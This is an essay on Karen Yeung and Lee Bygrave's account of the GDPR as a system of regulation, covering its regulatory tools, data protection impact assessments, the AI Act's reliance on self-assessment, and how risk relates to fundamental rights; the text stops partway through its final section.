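# Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave's account of the GDPR as a system of regulation

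## The GDPR and the complaints about it up to early 2021

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies, public bodies and charities of every size, and is known for being hard to understand. In *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime* (2021), the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave try to explain it using research on how regulation works. They treat the GDPR as an organised attempt to change what people and organisations do with data, and examine how it tries to do so.

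### What the law covers

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. This includes a name, an identification number, a location or an online identifier that points to someone. "Processing" covers almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and erasing it.

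Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If a shop keeps its customer list with a cloud company, the shop is the controller and the cloud company is normally its processor. The law does not cover purely personal or household activity, such as keeping a private address book. Firms outside the EU are covered if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

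Article 5 contains the core principles. A controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones ("purpose limitation"). It must also hold no more data than those purposes require ("data minimisation") and keep it secure.

Every member state has an independent data protection authority that interprets and enforces these rules, and Germany also has regional ones. An authority can issue a warning or reprimand, order a controller to change its practices, ban the processing, or impose a fine. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead. The European Data Protection Board, an EU body made up mainly of the national authorities, issues common guidance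 and settles disputes between them.

### From the mainframe to the GDPR

Yeung and Bygrave trace the GDPR's principles to the "fair information practice principles" of the early 1970s, the era of mainframe computers. These computers let institutions hold files on far more people than paper had allowed, and search those files far faster. Europeans also remembered that the Nazi state had used official records to identify Jews and others it persecuted.

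The EU wrote principles of this kind into its Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state must turn into national law, so the laws differed from country to country. In 2016 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, cited ending these differences as a reason for a single set of rules that would apply directly throughout the EU. The rules still allow some differences. For example, each member state may choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service using their data.

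*The European Union General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), an introduction for lawyers inside and outside the EU, describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the 1995 Directive. Yeung and Bygrave say the same of its principles, which most European lawmakers thought had held up well over time. The main addition to the principles was "accountability", which makes the controller responsible for complying and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. More of what was new is in the rules for applying and enforcing the principles, such as much larger fines and a duty to assess risky processing in advance.

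Article 1 gives the law two aims. The first is to protect people's fundamental rights under the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights, particularly the right to the protection of personal data. The second is the free movement of personal data within the EU, which no member state may restrict on data protection grounds. Yeung and Bygrave describe the second aim more broadly, as promoting a flourishing European data economy. Governments read it similarly, coupling the free flow of data with the development of the digital economy in the Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings* (2019). The two aims can conflict, since a company may profit from data that the people concerned would rather it did not have.

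### Regulatory governance

Regulatory governance is the study of organised attempts to change behaviour or manage risk. Its scholars come from across the humanities and social sciences and have written on subjects as different as fire safety, hospitals and banking. Yeung and Bygrave admit that the field's boundaries are broad and unsettled, but they see it as united by an interest in three functions that Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin named in their 2001 book *The Government of Risk*. Any system of control has to set a standard, check whether it is being met, and change behaviour if it is not. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems. A thermostat, for example, needs a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the heating.

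The GDPR's first two years provide an example of each function, though Yeung and Bygrave do not go through the law function by function. The GDPR's articles set the standards, and the European Data Protection Board fills in detail. By the end of 2019, the Board had adopted 10 new guidelines and 43 opinions, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied the first official review of the law.

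The authorities get their information largely from outside. In its *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR*, which covers roughly the first nine months, the European Data Protection Board counted 206,326 cases in 31 countries. Of these, 94,622 were complaints and 64,684 began when a controller reported a data breach of its own, so regulated organisations supplied much of the evidence about their own failures.

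The authorities used most of the powers they had to change behaviour. The European Commission recorded that between May 2018 and the end of November 2019, 22 authorities issued about 785 fines, 27 ordered controllers to bring their processing into line with the law, and 13 restricted or banned processing. Fines in the Board's nine-month overview came to just under 56 million euros, of which the French authority's fine on Google made up 50 million. The Commission's staff warned against judging the GDPR by the number of fines, because a ban on processing can be a stronger deterrent.

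More breach reports did not always lead to more corrective action. *GDPR One Year On* (2019), a summary of two early reviews by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives figures from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority of the United Kingdom, which was then still an EU member state. The office received about 14,000 breach reports in the GDPR's first year, up from some 3,300 the year before. Fewer than 0.5% of those it closed led to a fine or an improvement plan. The office took the figures as a sign that businesses were taking the law seriously, but the figures would also fit firms reporting everything because they were unsure of the threshold.

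### The complaints

The GDPR required the European Commission to review it after two years, and preparations for the review produced many official documents in 2019 and 2020. Yeung and Bygrave draw on these documents and on academic criticism to describe complaints about the law.

Small firms had trouble understanding the GDPR. Yeung and Bygrave cite the European Commission's *Multistakeholder Expert Group to support the application of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2019) for the finding that small and medium-sized firms had to buy costly advice from outside specialists. The report came from a panel that the Commission had set up to hear from business, civil society and others, and it does not represent the Commission's own opinion. A year later, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The GDPR two years on* quoted newer feedback from the panel to the same effect.

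These firms were unsure even about some very basic points. In a 2019 statement carried by EUbusiness, SMEunited, an association of small-business organisations, listed as the first difficulty telling whether one is a controller or a processor. The two have different duties, so a firm that cannot tell which it is cannot know what the law requires of it. Larger organisations were unsure too. Ropes & Gray's summary of the panel's report mentions contracts in which the stronger company apparently chose the label it preferred, regardless of who made the decisions about the data.

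The Council noted that the extra workload had fallen especially on small and medium-sized firms, and that some charities and voluntary associations were struggling with the paperwork. The GDPR does excuse organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their processing, but on conditions that, in the Council's words, "only seldom apply". In its review, *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment* (2020), the European Commission rejected exemptions based on size, arguing that an organisation's size does not indicate how much risk its processing creates. That is a fair point, since a company of ten people can run an app that records the health of a million, but it does not make the law any easier for a small company to read.

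Much of this evidence comes from trade associations, which have an interest in lighter duties. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which had no such interest, also acknowledged that small organisations had not found compliance easy.

A second complaint was about guidance. The Council of the European Union wrote that controllers and processors needed more clarification from the authorities and the Board, a passage Yeung and Bygrave quote as a "clear expression of impatience". Many guidelines already existed, since the Board had endorsed 16 from its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, before adding its own. According to the European Commission, people generally welcomed the Board's guidelines but wanted more concrete examples, and pointed to places where national guidance contradicted them. In its *Position paper on GDPR review* (2020), the technology industry body DIGITALEUROPE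 gave the example of organisations struggling to decide how long to keep data. The answer depends on local laws, and the authorities had offered little practical help with this.

Uncertainty burdens even firms that want to comply. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Yeung and Bygrave report, again from the expert panel, that some companies could not tell when this duty applied and so assessed everything they did. These companies spread their effort evenly, although the rule was meant to concentrate it on high-risk processing.

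The authorities also lacked money and staff. In the Board's first overview, most of the 17 authorities that answered its question about budgets said they needed an increase of 30 to 50%, and almost none received what they had asked for. Yet the Board also described the workload there as manageable for the moment. The Commission reported in its review that staff across all the authorities had grown by 42% and budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, but still called the situation "not yet satisfactory overall".

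Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority led 127 cross-border cases up to the end of 2019, more than any other authority. Yeung and Bygrave call it especially "undernourished", although the European Commission listed it among the authorities with the largest relative increases in staff. Both can be true, given the authority's initial resources and the companies it had to supervise. Several important decisions on large technology companies were still pending when the Commission reported in June 2020.

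The last complaint, from critics cited by Yeung and Bygrave, was that the GDPR's basic principles do not fit "data hungry" machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large numbers of examples. Purpose limitation depends on the controller knowing at the outset what the data is for, but the value of a large dataset often lies in uses that nobody foresaw. Data minimisation requires the controller to collect less, while the developer of a learning system usually wants more. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky stated the conclusion in the title of a 2017 article, "Incompatible". Yeung and Bygrave also cite a 2013 work by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, which predates the GDPR, so at least part of this criticism was aimed at principles the GDPR inherited.

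EU institutions did not accept that the law was out of date. The Council held that the GDPR was technologically neutral and already addressed the new challenges, though it also wanted clarification "as soon as possible" of how it applied to artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. The Commission likewise left the question of how to apply it to AI for the future. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a principle can formally cover a technology while leaving engineers with no idea how to apply it.

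The Council called the GDPR a success, and the Commission reported a general view that it had met its objectives, though both added that it was too early for definite conclusions. The European Data Protection Board, in its contribution to the review, described the first year and a half as successful. All three bodies had helped to propose, adopt or apply the law.

### The article

Yeung holds posts in both the law school and the school of computer science at the University of Birmingham. She had been writing since 2008 about design-based regulation, which builds safeguards into technical systems and working practices instead of relying on people to obey a rule. She had also served on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in 2018. Bygrave, of the University of Oslo, specialises in data protection law. He published a book on its rationale in 2002 and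 another on data privacy law in 2014, and he co-edited a large commentary on the GDPR, published in 2020. Their interests had already overlapped in his chapter on "hardwiring" privacy into technology, written for a 2017 handbook that Yeung co-edited.

The journal *Regulation & Governance* accepted Yeung and Bygrave's article on 29 March 2021, put it online on 4 May 2021 and printed it in volume 16(1) in 2022. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021, between the article's acceptance and its online publication. The article does not analyse the proposal. It refers to a Commission white paper of February 2020 for EU policy on AI, and Yeung and others wrote about the AI Act only later.

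Yeung and Bygrave's main stated aim is to clear up parts of the GDPR that even specialists find puzzling. Their secondary aim is to show that legal scholarship and regulatory governance research together explain such a law better than either does alone, and that combining them could also help judge whether other regulatory systems are effective and legitimate.

Yeung and Bygrave pursue these aims by asking three questions. The first is what tools the GDPR uses to change behaviour. The second is what a "risk" to a fundamental right could be, given that risk is ordinarily a matter of degree and a right is supposed to mark a boundary. The third is how far the authorities and the courts can clarify what the text leaves unclear.

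Yeung and Bygrave discuss AI in the introduction mainly to show why their method matters. Policy-makers and academics were debating how to regulate AI, and Yeung and Bygrave claim, without giving examples, that people in these debates were often unaware of research on regulatory governance.

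## The 2021 account of how the GDPR regulates, and its later use on the AI Act

### Broad principles and their cost

Yeung and Bygrave begin with the principles in Article 5, such as purpose limitation and data minimisation. Scholars of regulation distinguish process standards, which prescribe steps, from outcome standards, which prescribe a result and leave the method open. For example, requiring a factory to install a particular filter is a process standard, while limiting the soot that leaves its chimney is an outcome standard.

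Policy-makers have usually preferred outcome standards, because firms can choose their own method and inspectors can measure results such as air quality. But firms can cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Judging an outcome can also take expertise that regulators lack. Article 32 of the GDPR, on information security, carries this risk, though Yeung and Bygrave think it is limited because the authorities and the EU's cybersecurity bodies have a good deal of expertise and share it.

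The Article 5 principles govern how a controller handles data, as a process standard does, but they do so through values such as lawfulness and accuracy, so they fit neither type. A hospital cannot comply with data minimisation just by filling in a form, because someone has to judge whether it needs each item of data. Yeung and Bygrave suggest that lawmakers concentrated on procedure because they were unsure which interests were at stake and how technology would change. The values then made it harder to comply by working through a checklist. Yeung and Bygrave offer this as a possible motive, without evidence from the drafting.

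The principles are also very broad. In 1983 the legal scholar Colin Diver proposed three tests of a rule:

- Transparency: do the people it addresses agree on what its words mean?
- Accessibility: can they apply it to a real case without too much effort?
- Congruence: does it produce the behaviour that the rule-maker wanted?

A rule that does better on one test usually does worse on another. "Delete customer records after two years" would be transparent and accessible, but it would let one shop keep useless data for 23 months and force another to delete records it needs for a ten-year guarantee. Detailed rules also encourage "creative compliance", in which a firm obeys a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The GDPR instead lets a controller keep data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. This fits the aim much better, but each firm has to work out the period for itself,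 which DIGITALEUROPE's members were struggling to do.

A broadly worded rule can still be clear to people who share an understanding of its key terms. Julia Black, a scholar of financial regulation, has written of such groups as "interpretive communities". The nuclear power industry is small and close-knit, so its engineers and inspectors can largely agree on what a broad safety rule demands. The GDPR applies to plumbers, hospitals and social networks alike, and they have no such shared understanding, so most of them need a lawyer.

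Yeung and Bygrave argue that this may favour large firms. A large company can pay for advice more easily than a start-up, and can afford to fight in court over what a principle means. A broad principle can protect people from abuses of their data that nobody foresaw, but it is also harder to enforce against a company with a large litigation budget. The complaints from small firms support the point about advice. The point about litigation is plausible, but the article gives no figures on who wins such disputes.

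### Three tools

Yeung and Bygrave then ask how the law puts these principles into effect. They acknowledge that scholars classify regulatory tools in many ways and that no scheme has priority. They pick command and control, design-based regulation and meta-regulation because each describes an essential part of the GDPR, but not all of it.

The basic structure is command and control. The law sets out duties, and a controller or processor that breaks them risks a fine or a legal claim. The GDPR strengthened this side of the regime with much higher fines and new duties, for example on children's data (Article 8) and on reporting data breaches (Articles 33 and 34).

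Design-based regulation appears in Article 25, "data protection by design and by default". A controller must build the principles into its systems and working practices from the start. For example, an app might keep a user's location private unless the user chooses to share it. This approach is meant to make compliance largely automatic, since a system that never collects dates of birth cannot leak them.

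The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described software code and legislation as different ways of controlling behaviour, and later debate about the internet often treated them as rivals. Yeung and Bygrave reply that in Article 25, legislation shapes code by requiring controllers to write safeguards into it.

It is less clear how much Article 25 requires. The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu reads it as requiring controllers to design machine-learning models that people can interpret more easily, where technically and economically feasible. But the article does not mention machine learning. Its duties also depend on factors such as cost and the state of the art, which gives a controller plenty of room to argue that an opaque model was the best it could do. Authorities had still issued fines under Article 25 by 2020, so these qualifications have not made it unenforceable.

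In meta-regulation, organisations must develop their own systems for complying, rather than follow methods set by the regulator, and show the regulator that these systems work. The advantages are that an organisation knows its own operations better than an inspector does, and that it bears the burden of proving it complies. Articles 40 and 41 of the GDPR let industry associations draw up codes of conduct for their members. It is uncertain what legal status an approved code has, and in particular whether breaking the code also breaks the law.

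### The impact assessment

The most important piece of meta-regulation in the GDPR is the data protection impact assessment. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts processing, the controller decides whether the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk (Article 35(1)). How to judge this is a dispute of its own.
2. If so, the controller carries out an assessment. This must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures that will address them (Article 35(7)).
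3. If the assessment indicates a high risk in the absence of mitigating measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority (Article 36). Recital 84, part of the law's explanatory preamble, narrows this to risks that the controller cannot reduce by appropriate measures.
4. The authority can then use its ordinary powers, including a temporary or permanent ban on the processing (Article 58).

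The controller makes the first three decisions alone. If it wrongly concludes that the risk is low, or that its safeguards are good enough, the authority may never hear of the project. The controller does not have to publish the assessment, though authorities encourage controllers to do so.

Yeung and Bygrave contrast the GDPR's impact assessment with the older assessments it resembles. Public agencies used environmental impact assessments to inform their own decisions, and medical researchers had to submit theirs to an ethics committee. Under the GDPR, the organisation that wants to go ahead judges its own plan. This could help, because people who have to think through the risks themselves may come to take them seriously. It could also lead to what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which an organisation produces paperwork about control but exercises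 little of it.

Yeung and Bygrave find a precedent in Black's work on the 2008 financial crisis. British financial regulators had relied on banks to run their own internal controls, assuming that the banks wanted what the regulator wanted and were competent to manage their own risks. The crisis showed that both assumptions could be false, and Black called the result "myth-based" regulation. Yeung and Bygrave see a real risk that impact assessments will become myth-based too. The parallel is closest on motives, since an advertising company that assesses its own tracking has an obvious interest in the answer. It is looser on consequences, because bad controls can eventually bankrupt a bank, while the harm from a bad impact assessment falls mostly on people other than the controller. A controller therefore has even less reason than a bank to do the work well.

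The procedure also explains why the GDPR does not fit economists' division between ex ante regulation, in which a firm needs approval before it acts, and ex post regulation, in which it may act freely and answers for breaches later. Some early European data protection laws required a licence for many kinds of processing. The GDPR generally does not, so it resembles ex post regulation in that respect, but Articles 25, 35 and 36 all require controllers to do work before processing begins. The GDPR has moved much of the advance checking from the authority to the controller.

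### Evidence from practice

The 2021 article classifies these tools but does not measure their effects. Later studies give some idea of how organisations use them, though none compares firms that have the duties with similar firms that do not.

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals, 19 of them in Europe, across 17 countries between February and April 2025. Fourteen had developed their own assessment methods, so what counts as an impact assessment may differ considerably between organisations. About half of the 24 who discussed the thoroughness of assessments used or had seen a lightweight version, which some of them described as close to box-ticking. Five said organisations mostly carry out the assessment as an afterthought, when a system is already hard to change.

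The interviews also showed how a project can escape assessment. One professional warned about initial questionnaires that only ask whether a project uses personal data, because a manager who does not realise that something counts as personal data answers "no", and the process ends there. Eleven interviewees said they rarely or never involved the people whose data was at stake, while five said they did. The GDPR requires controllers to seek these people's views only "where appropriate".

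Wairimu and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, so the sample probably contains more committed specialists than average, and ordinary practice could be worse. But 11 of the 24 described their own approach as detailed, and some repeated their assessments as a project developed. Power's warning applies to much of this practice, but not all of it.

An earlier comparison of practice before and after the GDPR, *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), had similar findings. It reports that awareness of data protection had grown, but that templates mainly helped to demonstrate compliance and did less to protect data. It also notes that privacy professionals usually have no training in risk assessment, which is Black's problem of competence.

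*Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) examines the first official assessment of the German government's Corona-Warn-App, which alerted people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The assessment covered one technical component when it should have covered the processing as a whole. It took its list of problems from general IT security and had no consistent account of how the operators themselves might infringe people's rights. Outsiders could find these faults because they could read the assessment. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the law does not require such assessments to be published or reviewed by outside researchers, so similar faults elsewhere may go unnoticed.

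Some organisations do rely on impact assessments. *Fault Lines* (2026) is a study of local councils in the UK, which kept the duty to carry out these assessments after leaving the EU. Participants regarded the assessments as one of the main checks on inappropriate use of AI, but said that councils varied widely in their ability to carry them out.

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment relevant to Article 25, reported in *Sorry for bugging you so much*. They gave 30 professional software developers up to five hours to work on a prototype health app. Three of the tasks raised GDPR problems: deleting a user's account, including the data in backups; letting doctors search past treatments without seeing every patient's records; and sending advertising emails only to users who had agreed. Ten developers were told nothing about privacy, ten were told to comply with privacy rules,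 and ten were told to comply and could also message a privacy expert.

Of the 90 solutions, 79 did not comply. Horstmann and colleagues also counted attempts at a compliant solution, apparently including some that fell short. They found 3 out of 30 in the group without a prompt, 6 in the prompted group and 8 in the group with an expert. Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked whether their work complied, and many developers feared being a nuisance.

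The laboratory task leaves out the legal review that a large company might carry out before release, and ten people per group is too few to measure the effect of a prompt precisely. The study also has no baseline from before 2018, so it cannot show whether Article 25 improved anything. It does show a weakness in the idea of a law that enforces itself. Article 25 places its duty on the controller, but a programmer has to turn that duty into code, and most of these programmers failed to do so even when told to.

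### The AI Act as meta-regulation

Yeung later applied the same concepts to the AI Act. In a 2025 book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Yeung call the whole structure of that law meta-regulation and doubt that it will protect people well. Yeung was the main contributor to the part on enforcement, which draws on a lecture she gave in 2022, before the EU had settled the text of the Act. Smuha had coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, which included Yeung.

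The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" uses. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software used to sort job applications, score exams or decide who can get a loan. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images, and most are subject to no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

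The company that provides a high-risk system must set up internal procedures for managing quality and risk. For most of the stand-alone uses that the law lists, the company checks its own product against the law's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark used on products such as toys. No public authority inspects the system first. Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that the company pays. Smuha and Yeung conclude that public authorities are "twice-removed" from most of the checking.

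Smuha and Yeung regard the GDPR as better than the AI Act in one respect. Both laws use vague terms, but under the GDPR public authorities interpret them in published guidance, usually after consulting on a draft. Under the AI Act the Commission can issue guidelines, but they expect providers to follow technical standards written by two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standards are formally voluntary, but few companies would give up that presumption.

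Smuha and Yeung therefore ask who writes the standards. Large companies dominate the committees, because taking part takes a lot of time and money. Most of the experts are engineers and computer scientists with little knowledge of fundamental rights. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The standards bodies also sell their standards under copyright, though the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards.

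The contrast with the GDPR is limited, because a controller under the GDPR also assesses itself. It can keep the result private, whereas the AI Act requires providers to enter stand-alone high-risk systems in a public database. The two laws differ more clearly in who interprets them and in when an authority may act. A data protection authority can audit a controller without any sign of a problem, but according to Smuha and Yeung, an authority under the AI Act first needs sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk.

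Smuha and Yeung draw their evidence that self-assessment fails from other products. A 2018 study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared toy safety in the United States, which requires independent testing, with the EU, where manufacturers certify most toys themselves. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Smuha and Yeung also cite earlier studies that found more injuries to workers under self-assessment than under independent checks.

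They also cite the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many in Europe and elsewhere. The implants carried the CE mark, and a reputable German notified body had certified them. PIP had chosen a procedure under which the certifier audited the company's quality management and did not have to inspect the implants.

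Neither case transfers directly to AI. The number of recalls depends on how hard authorities look for dangerous toys as well as on how many there are, and the two markets differ in more than their certification rules. A laboratory can test a toy for lead or loose parts, but there is no agreed test of whether recruitment software respects fundamental rights. Independent testing might therefore achieve less for AI than for toys. But bad self-assessments would be harder to notice, since a rejected applicant rarely learns that the software was at fault.

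PIP committed fraud, which few systems of paperwork would catch. The case also weakens the simplest lesson from the toys, because PIP did have an outside certifier, but the certifier did not inspect the implants themselves. In this respect AI may be easier to regulate than implants, since an auditor could run thousands of invented job applications through recruitment software without harming anyone. The AI Act does not require such an audit for most high-risk uses.

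### Which duties apply now

Nobody can yet test these predictions on high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

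The timetable below follows European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
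| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices |

As of December 2026, all of the AI Act except the high-risk rules applies. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the duties on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. The amendment also softened the duty on companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it. They now only have to take measures that support this understanding.

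The reasons for the delay support Smuha and Yeung's view that the standards bodies are important. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and they missed both dates. The European Parliament and Council said that the late standards and member states' slow preparation had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In effect, legislators adjusted the timetable of a binding law partly to fit the work of two private organisations. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and concerns providers' quality management. It covers a company's internal systems, which are also what the certifier had audited at PIP. Standards on other subjects are still in preparation.

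Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time.

### Whether the mix is a strategy

Yeung and Bygrave conclude that the GDPR's tools form a "strategic mix" whose parts complement one another. They connect this mix with "smart" regulation, a school of thought that favours combining several tools over relying on one. In their view, all the tools are preventive. They cite a comparison by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who likens data protection to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Likewise, the law restrains organisations in advance from collecting ever more data.

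This interpretation makes sense of the text. Fines give controllers a reason to carry out assessments, assessments identify risks, and controllers can remove those risks through design. But tools that could support one another in principle may not do so in practice. An assessment carried out after the software is finished cannot guide its design, and five of the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed said assessments usually happen then. The article also does not show that lawmakers planned the combination. Some of it may have accumulated as the EU added new tools to principles from the 1970s.

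Yeung and Bygrave's conclusion about AI is more modest and better supported: it is "misleading and wrong-headed" to present the regulation of AI as a choice between heavy-handed commands and voluntary self-regulation. The GDPR is a counterexample because it makes self-assessment a legal duty backed by fines, and the AI Act is now another.

In their 2025 chapter, Smuha and Yeung mainly argue that the AI Act's middle way favours companies too much. They contrast the Act with the EU's rules on medicines, under which a company needs approval before it can sell a drug. Such a licence is neither self-regulation nor simply a command with a penalty attached. Requiring one for a few AI systems would also bring back the kind of advance approval that European data protection law has mostly abandoned.

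## What a "risk to fundamental rights" means: the 2021 answer and the dispute since

The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment depends on a "high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, but the GDPR never defines "risk". Its preamble mentions only that such risks vary in likelihood and severity and can come from processing that could cause "physical, material or non-material damage" (Recital 75). Yeung and Bygrave think the missing definition matters because "risk" and "rights" come from different traditions and do not obviously fit together.

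### Counting harms and marking boundaries

Ordinary risk assessment starts by naming an unwanted event. Yeung and Bygrave borrow an example from the philosopher Fritz Allhoff. A new technology would purify a lake but is toxic to the 100 fish that live there. A 20% risk means an expected loss of 20 fish. We can then compare that loss with the benefit of clean water, or with another technology that would kill only five.

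Fundamental rights cannot be measured in units. Yeung and Bygrave describe them as social constructs that protect the dignity of persons, and cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for the view that rights mark moral boundaries. Crossing one without justification is a serious wrong, even if it causes no measurable harm. An official who secretly reads a woman's letters and tells nobody has wronged her, though she has lost no money and may never find out.

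A deliberate violation of a fundamental right is more culpable than an accidental one, a violation can affect a few people or a whole population, and reading one letter is a smaller intrusion than reading five years of diaries. But Yeung and Bygrave deny that these differences let anyone simply rank violations from trivial to serious. They worry that the language of risk hides this. For example, a company might come to treat 20 violations as acceptable in exchange for a useful product.

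### Whose rights, and which interests

Yeung and Bygrave conclude that a controller has to consider everyone's rights, not only those of data subjects, because Article 35 of the GDPR refers to "natural persons" and also mentions the interests of "data subjects and other persons". For example, a lender might study its customers' data and then refuse loans to anyone from a certain district, which would affect residents who had never given it any data.

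The range of rights is also wide. Recital 4 lists free expression, religion, a fair trial and the freedom to conduct a business, among others, alongside privacy. The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert has pointed out that a risk to "rights and freedoms" triggers the assessment, but Article 35(1) then requires an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", which sounds much narrower. Yeung and Bygrave do not address this ambiguity and rely on the preamble for the broad reading. A controller that wants less work can therefore find some support in the text for the narrow reading.

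Some of the interests belong to society as a whole. Yeung and Bygrave follow Gellert in comparing data protection with environmental law. Data protection protects a democratic "commons", the moral and cultural conditions that people need to develop their own views and govern themselves. If people suspect that someone is recording what they read, they may read more cautiously, and public debate becomes poorer even if nobody uses the records. This harm is a good reason to have a general law on data, but it is hard to include in an impact assessment because each controller contributes only a little to it.

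### The proposed reconciliation

Yeung and Bygrave separate clear violations from borderline cases. If a plan would clearly violate fundamental rights, it cannot lawfully go ahead, however useful it might be. If it is unclear whether a plan would violate them, the controller must add safeguards, which must be stricter the more likely and severe the threatened violation is. Some borderline plans may still have to be dropped.

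The ban on clear violations needs a legal basis because, as the legal scholar Claudia Quelle had observed, the GDPR contains no separate duty to protect people from risks. Articles 24 and 25 only require controllers to take risks into account. Yeung and Bygrave find the basis in Article 5. In their view, processing that clearly violates fundamental rights also breaks that article's principle of lawfulness, fairness and transparency.

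Their example of a clear violation is a smart home assistant that continuously records and analyses everything people say to each other at home, and builds a detailed profile of each person for targeted advertising. They do not discuss whether consent would change their conclusion, but it could hardly settle the matter, since the person who bought the device cannot consent for a visitor.

They give no worked example of a borderline case, but we can make one by changing the home assistant example. Suppose a device in an elderly woman's flat listens for falls. It analyses sound locally and deletes it at once, unless it detects a fall, in which case it sends her daughter a 30-second clip. The purpose is good and the woman wants the device. But a false alarm could send her daughter a private conversation, perhaps with a nurse who did not know about the microphone.

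The company would have to estimate how often false alarms happen and what they would reveal. If they are rare, a warning light and ten seconds to cancel might be enough. If staff also listened to the clips to improve the software, strangers would hear private conversations, so the company would need stricter safeguards, such as separate permission from everyone recorded and prompt deletion. If it kept all the sound and used it to build advertising profiles, the plan would be the same as in the original example, and on this account no safeguard would make it lawful.

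### Interferences and violations

Probability fits this solution fairly easily, since we can ask how likely a violation is without ranking violations by how serious they are. Severity is harder to fit, because if safeguards must increase with severity, someone must judge that one threatened violation is worse than another, and Yeung and Bygrave distrust that kind of ranking.

European human rights law offers a solution because it distinguishes interfering with a right from violating it. A police search of a home interferes with the right to privacy, but violates it only if the search is not sufficiently justified. Yeung and Bygrave use this distinction when they describe the wrong as an "unjustified" interference and allow exceptions that are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

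The EU's Court of Justice has to measure how serious an interference with a right is in order to decide whether it is proportionate, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, citing Malgieri and Santos (2025), *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. We can therefore read "severity" as the seriousness of the interference and "violation" as a yes-or-no verdict. The fall detector interferes more with privacy when staff listen to the clips, whether or not a court would find a violation.

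This removes the contradiction, I think, but... two difficulties remain.

Grading interferences with privacy does not provide a way to compare different rights. For example, a company that can afford only one safeguard may have to choose whether to guard against a small chance of discriminating against job applicants or a near-certain loss of some of their privacy.

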